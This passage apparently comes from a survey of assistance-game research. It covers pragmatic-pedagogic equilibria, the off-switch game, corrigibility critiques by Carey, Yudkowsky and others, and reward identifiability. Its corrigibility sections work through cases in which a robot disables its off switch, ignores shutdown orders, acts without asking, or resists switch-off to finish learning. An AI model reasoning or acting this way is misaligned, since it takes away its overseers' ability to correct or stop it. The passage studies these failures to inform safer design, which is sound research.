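b′(θ) ∝ P(a^H | s, b, a^R, θ) × b(θ).

The robot itself makes no random choices. It picks the action with the highest expected Q, averaging over the possible values of θ according to its belief and over what the human might do next in each case. Finally, a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of acting now through the value of the situation that follows, ties the turns together:

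Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ) = r(s, a^H, a^R; θ) + γ E[Q(s′, b′, a^H′, a^R′; θ)].

The primes mark the next turn, and E is an average over what might happen in it. The next robot action, a^R′, is the one the robot would choose with its new belief b′.

These equations are circular. Q determines how the human chooses, how she chooses determines what the robot infers, and what the robot infers affects Q. A solution, called the pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium, is a *fixed point* where her choice rule and the robot's interpretation of her choices are each right given the other.

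The fixed point also prevents an infinite regress. The robot needs a belief about the human's goal, she needs a belief about the robot's belief to predict what it will do, the robot then needs a belief about hers, and so on. Fisac and colleagues assume that she can work out b, either by calculating it or by watching the robot, and they treat her misjudgements as part of the noise that β describes. Since the robot also knows her choice rule, neither player has anything further to guess about the other's beliefs. A computer then only has to find a choice rule and an interpretation that are consistent with each other, and it does this backwards from the last turn. In that turn there is no later behaviour to influence, so Q is just the reward. The computer uses the values from each turn to find the fixed point for the turn before.

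### Soup or salad

Fisac and colleagues tested the solution in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. The human and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast. They earn a reward only if they make the meal the human wants, which she can't or won't tell the robot.

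In the main example, the human wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. She acts the same way whether the robot is literal or pragmatic, and in the second turn she waits. The literal robot, which assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe, doesn't change its mind and fails to make soup. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used that turn to add spinach, so it makes soup.

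In a shortened version of the example, the tomatoes are already chopped and the bread is toasted, so soup needs only the purée and salad needs only the spinach. The human can chop spinach or wait, and then the robot makes the last move. The right meal is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The robot assigns soup a probability of 30%, and β is 5.

A literal robot assumes the human acts as if the robot already knew which recipe she wanted. If she wanted salad, waiting for the robot to chop the spinach would then work as well as chopping it herself, so the robot expects her to wait half the time. A pragmatic robot makes soup if she waits, and it expects her to anticipate this and chop the spinach herself if she wants salad.

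| How the robot interprets her | P(she waits) if she wants soup | P(she waits) if she wants salad | Robot's probability for soup after a wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 99% | 50% | 46% |
| Pragmatic | 99% | 1% | 98% |

The literal robot still assigns salad a higher probability and adds the spinach. The pragmatic robot makes soup, as it assumed she would expect, so the choice rule is consistent with the interpretation.

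Malik and colleagues found a more striking case in a similar cooking game. A human who wants a sandwich does nothing in the first turn, although she could have prepared one of its ingredients. Several of those ingredients also go into the soup, so preparing one might mislead the robot. She wastes a step solely to signal what she wants.

### How much the simulated teams gained

Fisac and colleagues also ran ChefWorld with four recipes, all equally likely at the start. They compared the new solution with standard IRL, in which the human acts as an expert who ignores what the robot infers. The success rates were:

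| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Rational human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pragmatic-pedagogic | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

When success is worth 1 and failure 0, a human with β = 1 chooses a certain success over a certain failure 73% of the time. This rises to 92% with β = 2.5 and 99% with β = 5. At β = 1 she makes so many mistakes that interpreting her well hardly helps, but at β = 2.5 the pragmatic-pedagogic pair does about as well as the IRL pair does with a perfectly rational human.

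The humans in this table were simulated and followed the choice rule their robot assumed. The results therefore show how much a correct model of a teaching human helps, but not whether real people fit that model. Both the human's behaviour and the robot's differ between the two rows, so the comparison doesn't show which change produced the gain.

Malik and colleagues separated the two by pairing each kind of simulated human with each kind of robot in a game with four recipes and three ingredients. "Noisy" here means Boltzmann-rational.

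| | Robot expects a rational teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a rational expert who ignores it | Robot expects a noisy expert who ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational human, teaches | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Noisy human, teaches | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Rational human, ignores the robot | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Noisy human, ignores the robot | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

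Most of the gain came from the human teaching. Averaged over the four robots, the success rate for noisy humans rose from 41% to 91% when the humans taught. The choice of robot mattered much less, and a literal robot that expected perfect choices did as well with teachers as the pragmatic robots.

### Conventions, beliefs and computing time

A game can have more than one pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human with a red and a blue button and a robot that can fetch a red or a blue object. The obvious convention is to press red for the red object. But if the human thinks the robot will interpret red as blue, she should press red when she wants the blue object, and the robot should then fetch the blue one. The calculation alone doesn't determine which convention to use. People tend to settle on the one that stands out, which economists call a focal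 point. Fisac and colleagues leave building this into robots to later work.

Some equilibria are also worse than others, as in Hadfield-Menell's lava example. In the shortened kitchen game, if the robot responds to a wait by adding spinach, the meal will be salad whatever the human does. She then chooses at random, so the robot learns nothing from a wait and adding spinach remains the right response. This pair of strategies makes the right meal 70% of the time, compared with 99% for the pair in which waiting means soup.

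Another difficulty is that the human has to know what the robot believes. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has the human estimate this instead. The simulated human keeps 100 guesses about the robot's belief. Each time the robot acts, she gives more weight to the guesses that make its action more likely, then draws a new set of guesses in proportion to the weights, a technique called a particle filter. In versions of ChefWorld and a grid game, the robot ended up closer to her true preferences than with three earlier algorithms, one of which had a noisy human who made no such estimate. The robot can't see her estimate, so it still uses a shortcut and calculates as if the estimate were correct.

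Li and colleagues also found that an accurate estimate of the robot's belief isn't enough for value alignment. The human's estimate matched the robot's belief after about 260 steps with β = 1, 140 steps with β = 5 and 80 steps with β = 10. But the robot became more confident of her true preference with β = 5 than with β = 10. Li and colleagues suggest that very rational humans produce fewer instructive actions. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Fisac and colleagues, where success kept rising up to perfect rationality, so the approximations in the newer algorithm may partly explain Li and colleagues' result.

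The robot could also tell people what it has learned. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) consider a family teaching a robot to set the table. On Monday one person teaches it about the cutlery, and on Thursday another shows it where the mug goes. When the first person comes back, they waste time teaching it about the mug because they don't know it has already learned this. To prevent this, the robot starts each teacher's turn by showing two table arrangements and marking the one it has learned to prefer.

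Mirenzi and Admoni compared two ways for a robot to choose what to show its teachers. It can summarise its average belief, or it can model what a teacher thinks it knows and correct the biggest error. They tested both in simulations with four teachers who took turns. The number of rounds the robot needed grew in proportion to the number of features in the reward. With 20 features, that comes to about 16 rounds for teachers who always knew the robot's belief, 19 for teachers who got corrections, and 22 for teachers who got no information. At that size, summaries were no better than giving no information. A robot that chose its own questions needed about 32 rounds, because a yes-or-no answer can rule out only half of the possibilities on average, while a teacher who knows the reward can pick an example that rules out more.

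In a study with 101 people, who took turns with a simulated teacher they couldn't see, corrections again gave the robot a more accurate estimate of the goal than silence or summaries did. The effects were small. Measured in standard deviations of the differences between conditions, the average improvement was 0.3 over silence and 0.24 over summaries. When Mirenzi and Admoni counted only progress in the participants' own rounds, corrections had no clear advantage over summaries. The method also brings back part of the regress, because the robot must assume that people revise their picture of the robot exactly as it expects.

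Computing the equilibrium is also hard because it means solving a modified POMDP. Fisac and colleagues point out that POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, so they are at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Malik and colleagues found a shortcut that works out the human's best action directly. In a small game with two ingredients and three recipes, it cut the time from 395 seconds to 0.11. The older method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved a game with six in 0.31 seconds. But Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider even the improved planning too slow for a robot that has to respond while someone is waiting.

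### When one round of reasoning is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac look for games in which the robot can skip most of this planning. Their robot models a short series of players instead of searching for a fixed point. The first is a human who ignores the robot. The second is a literal robot that expects this human and responds to her with some noise. The third is a pedagogic human who chooses her actions with the literal robot in mind. The real robot expects the pedagogic human and gives the best response to her.

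The block-building game, in which the human may want two more blocks at the side or one at the side and one on top, shows what the extra reasoning achieves. Let b again be the literal robot's probability that she wants the side-only shape. A perfectly rational expert starts at the side with probability 1 if she wants that shape and ½ if she wants the mixed one, so Bayes' rule gives the ceiling on the robot's belief after a block at the side:

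b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

The robot puts the next block at the side only if this probability is more than ½, so the human can't correct it when b is below 1/3. The literal robot in the shortened kitchen game has the same problem. Waiting is the only sensible move for someone who wants soup, but one of two sensible moves for someone who wants salad, so seeing the person wait raises a 30% prior on soup to at most 46%.

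Now let the pedagogic human consider how the literal robot will respond. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1. Suppose that b is 20% and that the imagined literal robot chooses its response by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Her expected scores are then:

| | She starts at the side | She starts on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the side-only shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Wants the mixed shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

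Starting on top and starting at the side were equally good for someone who wanted the mixed shape and ignored the robot. Once she takes the robot into account, she does better to start on top, because the literal robot can infer exactly what she wants from a block there, while a block at the side leaves it in some doubt. Starting at the side is now the best move only for someone who wants the side-only shape, so the pragmatic robot can be certain of her goal when it sees a block there, however low b was.

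The signal depends on noise in the imagined robot. A literal robot that always chose the best response would complete the mixed shape after either start, so the two starts would again be equally good for someone who wanted that shape. With a low b, making the imagined robot more reliable exponentially shrinks the difference between the human's options, and a noisy human may then overlook it. With the values in the table, the pragmatic robot's probability for the side-only shape after a block at the side is 31% if the real human has β = 1, 53% at β = 3 and 71% at β = 5.

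Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game *action-separable* if the pedagogic human's best actions for each goal differ from her best actions for every other goal, and if using them loses the team no reward. The proof that one round of reasoning is enough in these games assumes that both players are perfectly rational. The robot learns the goal from her first action without the team losing reward, so the team does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start, and no pair of policies can do better than that.

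A program can check whether a game qualifies in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. With ten goals and three actions for each player, that is 90 combinations, compared with the 177,147 options that the original reduction has to consider in each turn. But a game of this size can't pass the check, because the human has only three actions and so can't give each of the ten goals its own signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work the cases in which one action suits several goals and the robot would need more than one step to identify the right one.

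### When people are not teaching

A pragmatic robot can draw the wrong conclusion if the human isn't trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that watches someone walk to a destination in order to learn whether it may cross the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher would take the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose both a literal and a pragmatic robot start at 50% and see the person take the pavement. The literal robot lowers its probability that grass is allowed to 33%, while the pragmatic robot becomes almost certain that it is forbidden. If grass is allowed and the person just happened to take the pavement, the pragmatic robot is wrong.

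Dragan was also an author of the 2017 paper. She and Milli asked which mistake is worse, taking a teacher literally or treating someone who isn't teaching as a teacher. They proved that in every game where both players receive the same payoff, the four pairings rank as follows, with ties possible:

1. pragmatic robot, human who teaches
2. literal robot, human who teaches
3. literal robot, human who doesn't teach
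4. pragmatic robot, human who doesn't teach

The proof compares each pairing with the next one in the ranking. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a teacher, so the first pairing is at least as good as the second. With a literal robot, a teacher does at least as well as someone who isn't teaching, since otherwise there would be no reason to teach, so the second is at least as good as the third. The literal robot is the best response to someone who isn't teaching, so the third is at least as good as the fourth. The noisy players of Malik and colleagues follow the same order, with success rates of 97%, 75%, 48% and 41%.

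Given this ranking, the literal robot is the better choice for a designer who wants to guard against the worst case. Which robot does better on average also depends on how many people teach and how much is at stake in each case. With the figures from Malik and colleagues, the pragmatic robot gains 22 percentage points with a teacher and loses about 7 with someone who ignores it, so it does better on average if more than about a quarter of people teach.

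Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. Each robot had to guess which of eight reward functions the person had in mind. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal robot did better than the pragmatic one even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant.

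One reason may be that people vary. Only 70% of the participants asked to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one in the simulation, so real teachers must also differ from the model in some way that the mixture doesn't capture.

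A better model of people didn't solve the problem either. A blend of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the teachers' actions much better than either did alone, but a robot that used it was no better at guessing the reward. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting actions and worse for inferring goals. In their example, people with goal 1 choose action A twice and B once, while people with goal 2 choose B twice and C four times. One model matches these frequencies exactly. A second gets goal 1 right but swaps the frequencies of B and C for goal 2. The exact model gives the nine observed actions four times the probability that the second does. But only B is ambiguous, and because the second model overestimates how often people with goal 2 choose it, it favours the right goal in two of the three cases. It gives the nine true goals a joint probability of 14.8%,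 against 12.5% for the exact model. This reversal depends on a prior that treats the goals as equally common, when goal 2 is twice as common in the data. With the correct prior, the exact model would also be better for inferring goals.

These results are a serious reason for caution about pragmatic robots, but they come from a setting without interaction, where each person gave a demonstration and the robot made a guess. In the game of Fisac and colleagues, the human sees what the robot does and can respond in the next turn. Malik and colleagues ran a small interactive pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two simulated robots, one pragmatic and one literal. The pragmatic robot did clearly better with five recipes, but only about as well as the literal one with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 people preferred the pragmatic robot. They knew which robot expected them to teach, so the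 study doesn't show what happens when people don't know, though many reported behaving in much the same way with both.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, even if its model of her is wrong, and so gives her more control over the result. They add that literal robots are known to be overconfident. The grass example shows that pragmatic robots can be overconfident too, so the argument about control is the stronger one.

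The block-building game shows what that control costs. Suppose again that 20% of people want the side-only shape, and that everyone acts perfectly rationally, whether or not they teach. The success rates are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human ignores the robot | 80% | 60% |
| Human teaches | 80% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot does better on average only if more than half of people teach. If 10% of people wanted the side-only shape instead of 20%, the threshold would be 78%. The two robots also fail different people. The literal robot always builds the mixed shape, so the 20% who want the side-only shape never get it, whatever they do. If nobody teaches, the pragmatic robot fails the 40% who want the mixed shape but start at the side. They could have got it by starting on top, and can do that next time if they work out what went wrong.

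## The off-switch game: does uncertainty about the goal make a machine accept correction?

In the block-building game, the human can influence the robot only through her own moves. An off switch gives her more direct control, provided the robot doesn't disable it. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable it even without a survival instinct, because the robot can't earn reward while switched off. Russell (2017) sums this up as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and proposes leaving the robot uncertain about its objective.

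Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tested this proposal with a small assistance game. The robot has a plan that is worth U to the human. She knows U, while the robot only has a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act without giving her a chance to stop it, for example by disabling the switch. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
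- It can defer, which means telling her the plan and waiting. If she lets it go ahead, the result is worth U, and if she switches it off, 0.

A rational human allows the plan if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Deferring to her is therefore worth U or 0, whichever is larger, and on average

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the value of the better of the robot's two alternatives to deferring, which are acting and switching itself off. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0 for any value of U. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better.

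Suppose a robot vacuum can shampoo the carpet, switch itself off, or defer to its owner by proposing the plan and letting her decide. It estimates a 60% chance that shampooing is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, because the dye might run. Shampooing has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. Deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she stops the plan whenever it is bad.

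The robot gains from deferring only because her decision depends on U. If lightning pressed the switch half the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth half of 2, or 1, so the robot would do better to act.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose that the owner makes the wrong decision with probability p. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p = 6 − 10p.

At p = 0.4 this falls to 2, the value of acting, and the advantage is gone. The limit is much lower for a more confident robot:

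| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if she makes no mistakes | Error rate at which the advantage vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

With equal stakes on both sides, the robot defers only if she is less likely than it is to be wrong about the plan. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring, so it overrides her if there is any chance she might make a mistake.

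Sometimes this is what we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. For less extreme cases, they assume that the human is Boltzmann-rational, so her mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

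σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows a plan worth U, π′ is its slope, and a correction is any decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the corrections were random. The first term makes up for this loss if the robot is uncertain enough and her decisions depend strongly enough on U.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justified strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, because it became worse at choosing which plan to propose. The loss was greater when the robot had more plans to choose from.

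### Obeying orders or inferring what is behind them

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied a robot that learns about the reward from a series of orders. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot may carry it out or do something else. A blindly obedient robot always follows the order. The alternative is a robot that uses IRL to infer the reward from her orders and takes the action that looks best.

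With a correct model, the robot that infers the person's preferences does at least as well on average in every round as the robot that always obeys, because it can also obey and departs from an order only when it expects to do better. If she is perfectly rational, it never has reason to depart, so it always obeys too. If she makes mistakes, it gradually learns to follow only her good orders. Its long-run advantage is largest with people who make many mistakes, though it also learns more slowly from them.

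A wrong model can reverse this result. Suppose the reward is again a weighted sum of features, the robot knows two of them, and three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both. No set of weights makes the middle action better than both of the others, so if the person orders it, the robot treats the order as a mistake. But she may have chosen it because it is quiet, which the robot can't take into account because it has no feature for noise. In simulations with ten relevant features, robots that were missing some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the blindly obedient one.

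Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few. They also propose a test for missing features. It uses a robot that has no prior and picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable. If its model is good, this robot should nearly always agree with the first order it gets. So it obeys the first ten orders regardless and checks how often it would have chosen the same action if it had seen only that order. If the agreement is poor, the robot is probably missing features, so it goes on obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

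### Carey's objection

The test detects only some errors. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot whose software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. Whenever the human orders the good one, the robot's prediction looks correct, so it passes the test and may then carry out the bad one forever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot ignores every order to shut down.

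Carey's main example is a robot with a sign error in its reward function. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the human knows which holds. In 10% of cases, a programming error turns the loss for θ = 1 into a gain, so the robot values the risky action at 54 when θ = 1. This robot is still uncertain about θ, but it values the risky action above the safe one in both cases, so nothing the human says can make it choose the safe action. The error and θ = 1 coincide in 5% of cases. Averaged over all games, the resulting losses come to 2.5 points per game. No game can score more than 2, so the average score is negative whatever the human does.

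Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to follow it. In the off-switch game, a robot with this error is sure that U is positive, so it sees no benefit in deferring. An error in the prior can have the same effect.

If the robot is hard-coded to follow the command, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one anyway. This earns 1 point in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can avoid situations where the command works, the faulty robot does so and the large losses return. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly. A reward exactly equal to what it would have earned by carrying on works only if avoiding the button would reduce its total reward. If it could gain even slightly by using the button's parts for something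 else, it would avoid the button again.

Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant for cases where everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the prior and reward function being correct. Carey would prefer a small module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify, and a robot with no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks such a system could be described as an assistance game, but doesn't construct one.

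### A robot with nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, objects that uncertainty is temporary, a problem he calls *fully updated deference*. A robot that defers because the human knows more about U has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can. If it can foresee this, it may have a reason to resist being switched off now, so that it can finish learning and then act. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as a reply from Yudkowsky's institute to Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

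In the carpet example, suppose the owner is wrong 10% of the time, so deferring is worth 5 and acting at once is worth 2. If her decision is the only source of information, the robot defers. But if it could disable the switch, find out the true U by studying her behaviour and then decide for itself, that would be worth 6, so it would disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their model, in which her decision is the robot's only evidence. Hiding the evidence wouldn't solve the problem, because the robot defers only to the extent that her choices are informative.

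Defenders of assistance games can reply that a robot in this position is right to ignore her mistakes, because if it really has learned U, doing so gives her 6 instead of 5. The harm comes from a robot that has learned the wrong U and is sure of it, which can happen if its prior excludes what she wants or if it misunderstands how she makes choices. On this view, fully updated deference is dangerous for the same reason as Carey's sign error. This reply moves the difficulty to the prior and the model of human choice, which critics consider the harder part. They wanted an off switch because they don't expect anyone to get those right.

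In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell puts his hope in machines that remain uncertain about things their designers didn't think of. One example is a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. A machine unsure how people feel about the sky's colour has a reason to ask first.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, doubts that uncertainty is enough even here, and adapts another example from the book to show why. An assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because there is a 90% chance that she wants the hotel, and it is then worth 45 on average. The advantage of asking disappears if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer doesn't reflect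 what she wants, perhaps because the assistant misheard her or she is deceiving herself.

In Neth's example, the assistant would still choose to hear her answer, since free information can't make it worse off. But with a 2% error rate, it would book the hotel whatever she said. Deferring requires more than valuing information, because the assistant must also give up the option of ignoring the answer. Whether it defers depends on its prior, and Neth points out that a good prior may be as hard to write down as a good reward function. Some machines might even decline the information. For example, one that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it.

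### When human and robot know different things

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the plan. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code that would delete files from a person's computer. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is meant for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

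| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. In the best pair of policies, which is worth 1.75, the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, while she answers as before. It bypasses her half the time, although she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

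Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. The second result resembles fully updated deference. When neither condition holds, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks if she can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, it asks about one of the two kinds of code and runs the other without asking. The average result improves from 1 to 1.33, but a person who cares about keeping control as well as about good results might still prefer seeing only the first digit.

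Repeating the game also changes the robot's incentives. Freedman and Gleave, in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, consider a game of 100 rounds in which the robot has two possible actions. It proposes the first and the human tells it to shut down. It learns that the first action is bad, but shutting down would mean giving up 99 rounds in which the second might be good, so it stays on and proposes that one next. The problem goes away if she can also answer "wait", because the robot can then infer from an order to shut down that she doesn't want the other action either. The best robot also sometimes acts without asking, since a household robot that checks before it picks up each mug would be useless. These failures are milder than the ones Carey describes, because the robot that refuses to shut down still doesn't carry out the plan she rejected.

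Another approach is to make deference itself an objective. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the machine five objectives: deferring to people, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss of deference. Nayebi proves that such a machine accepts shutdown in the one-round game of Garber and colleagues, and extends the guarantees to games with several steps. This avoids the problem of fully updated deference because the machine doesn't need to be uncertain about U to defer. However, a programmer could still make a sign error in the deference objective.

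Putting deference first also brings back the problem of the toddler in the car, because the machine will follow bad orders as well as good ones. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the aim so that it applies only in certain circumstances, which someone then has to specify, because the right response to a shutdown request can vary from case to case.

### Would an imitator let itself be switched off?

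A pure imitator has no belief about U and doesn't weigh acting against deferring. It accepts shutdown only if the demonstrations imply that it should. If the people in the recordings stopped 95% of the time when told to, a good copy will stop about as often in similar situations. It has no reward to protect, so none of the calculations above gives it a reason to disable the switch. But it also copies any reluctance in the demonstrations, so if the demonstrators tended to finish the room before they answered, it will too.

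Demonstrations may also contain no shutdown commands. When an owner steers a vacuum robot by remote control, nobody orders her to stop, and the recording ends when she has finished. A policy cloned from her runs has no example of how to respond to such an order, so its response depends on how the trained model generalises. An assistance-game robot can work out a response to an order it has never heard before, but that response may be wrong if its prior or its model of the human is wrong.

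Designers can add examples of people complying with shutdown orders to the training data, or reward a trained system for complying. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts that rewarding compliance could plausibly make deference stable, but leaves open whether that deference would carry over to situations unlike those in training.

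## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person values

An assistance-game robot learns what its owner wants largely by watching what she does. Her behaviour will fit many different reward functions, even if a single reward function can represent her wishes, she never makes a mistake, and the robot watches her forever. The simplest is a constant function, which gives every outcome the same score and so makes every action optimal, including the ones she took.

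Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every score doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does adding a point to every time step if nobody can change how long the task lasts. Other differences in scoring start to matter when the robot's surroundings change.

### Which ambiguities matter

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly which reward functions a machine can't distinguish by observing a person's behaviour, even with unlimited data and a correct model of how the person chooses. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, the machine can't detect two kinds of difference between reward functions.

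One is *potential shaping*. Give each state s any number Φ(s), pay γΦ(s′) on arrival in the next state, and charge Φ(s) on departure:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose Φ is 10 in the kitchen doorway and 0 everywhere else, and γ = 0.9. Reaching the doorway then earns a bonus of 9. Leaving it a step later brings a penalty of 10, which is discounted to 9 at the time of arrival, so the two cancel and no plan gains or loses by going through the doorway.

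The other hidden difference is how an action's reward depends on its result when the result is uncertain. Only the average reward affects her choice, so her behaviour doesn't reveal the reward for each possible result. Neither difference changes how policies rank, as long as the robot works in the same environment and with the same discount factor.

As in the navigation experiment, a robot that expects people to choose perfectly learns less than one that expects some noise in their choices. If a person always walks round a vase, the robot can't tell whether knocking it over would be slightly worse than the detour or a disaster. And if she always takes the left of two equally good routes out of habit, it can't tell that the right one would have done as well.

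*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) traces the ambiguity in inferred rewards to the fact that choice probabilities depend only on differences between the values of the actions available in a state, so raising all the values equally doesn't change the choices. Designers can add a rule that picks one reward function from each indistinguishable group, but the rule is a convention, and they learn nothing more about the person from it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers more general states and actions, including continuous ones, and adds that behaviour can't reveal the rewards of situations that never come up. According to *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), it can be impossible to recover the exact rewards in a two-player game from a single fixed pair of policies.

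To see what happens when the environment changes, suppose that the owner can mop the floor or do nothing, which is worth 0. When she mops, the bucket tips over 10% of the time. Two reward functions explain her decision to mop equally well:

| | Clean floor | Spill | Average with 10% spills | Average with 9% spills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | −5 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| Rival reward | −1,000 | 9,004 | 0.4 | −99.64 |

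If the robot has learned the rival reward and gets a slightly steadier bucket, it will not mop because spills have become too rare. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in how actions lead to results, however small, can cause an error like this. In the worst case, two reward functions that looked identical before the change rank policies in opposite orders after it.

Changing the discount factor has the same effect. With γ = 0.99, the bonus for reaching the doorway is still 9, but the penalty for leaving it, discounted to the time of arrival, is now 9.9. The robot loses 0.9 by going through the doorway, so it won't do so to reach a kitchen worth half a point.

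These are worst cases. A sensible prior would give little weight to a reward function that scores a spill at 9,004. Varied evidence also helps. If the robot sees the owner mop with buckets that tip at different rates, the rival reward no longer fits. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments guarantee transfer even when the exact reward function is unknown.

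### Three explanations of one choice

So far we have assumed that the machine knows how the person turns her wants into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what it can learn without knowing this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her biases, mistakes and false beliefs. The machine sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to work out both R and p.

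Suppose that the owner steers the robot left, to the kitchen, when she could have steered it right, to the living room. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Score for kitchen | Score for living room | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with R | +1 | −1 | Takes the highest score | Cleaning the kitchen |
| Anti-rational, with −R | −1 | +1 | Takes the lowest score | Cleaning the living room |
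| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Goes left whatever the scores | Nothing in particular |

All three predict that she goes left, so seeing her do it again, however often, can't distinguish between them. The same construction works for everything she does in her life. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore its reward function and always produce her policy. Her behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

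More data can't help, since the proof already assumes the machine has complete data on what she would do in every situation. In this respect the problem is worse than the ambiguity in the mopping example, which shrinks as the robot gets data from more environments.

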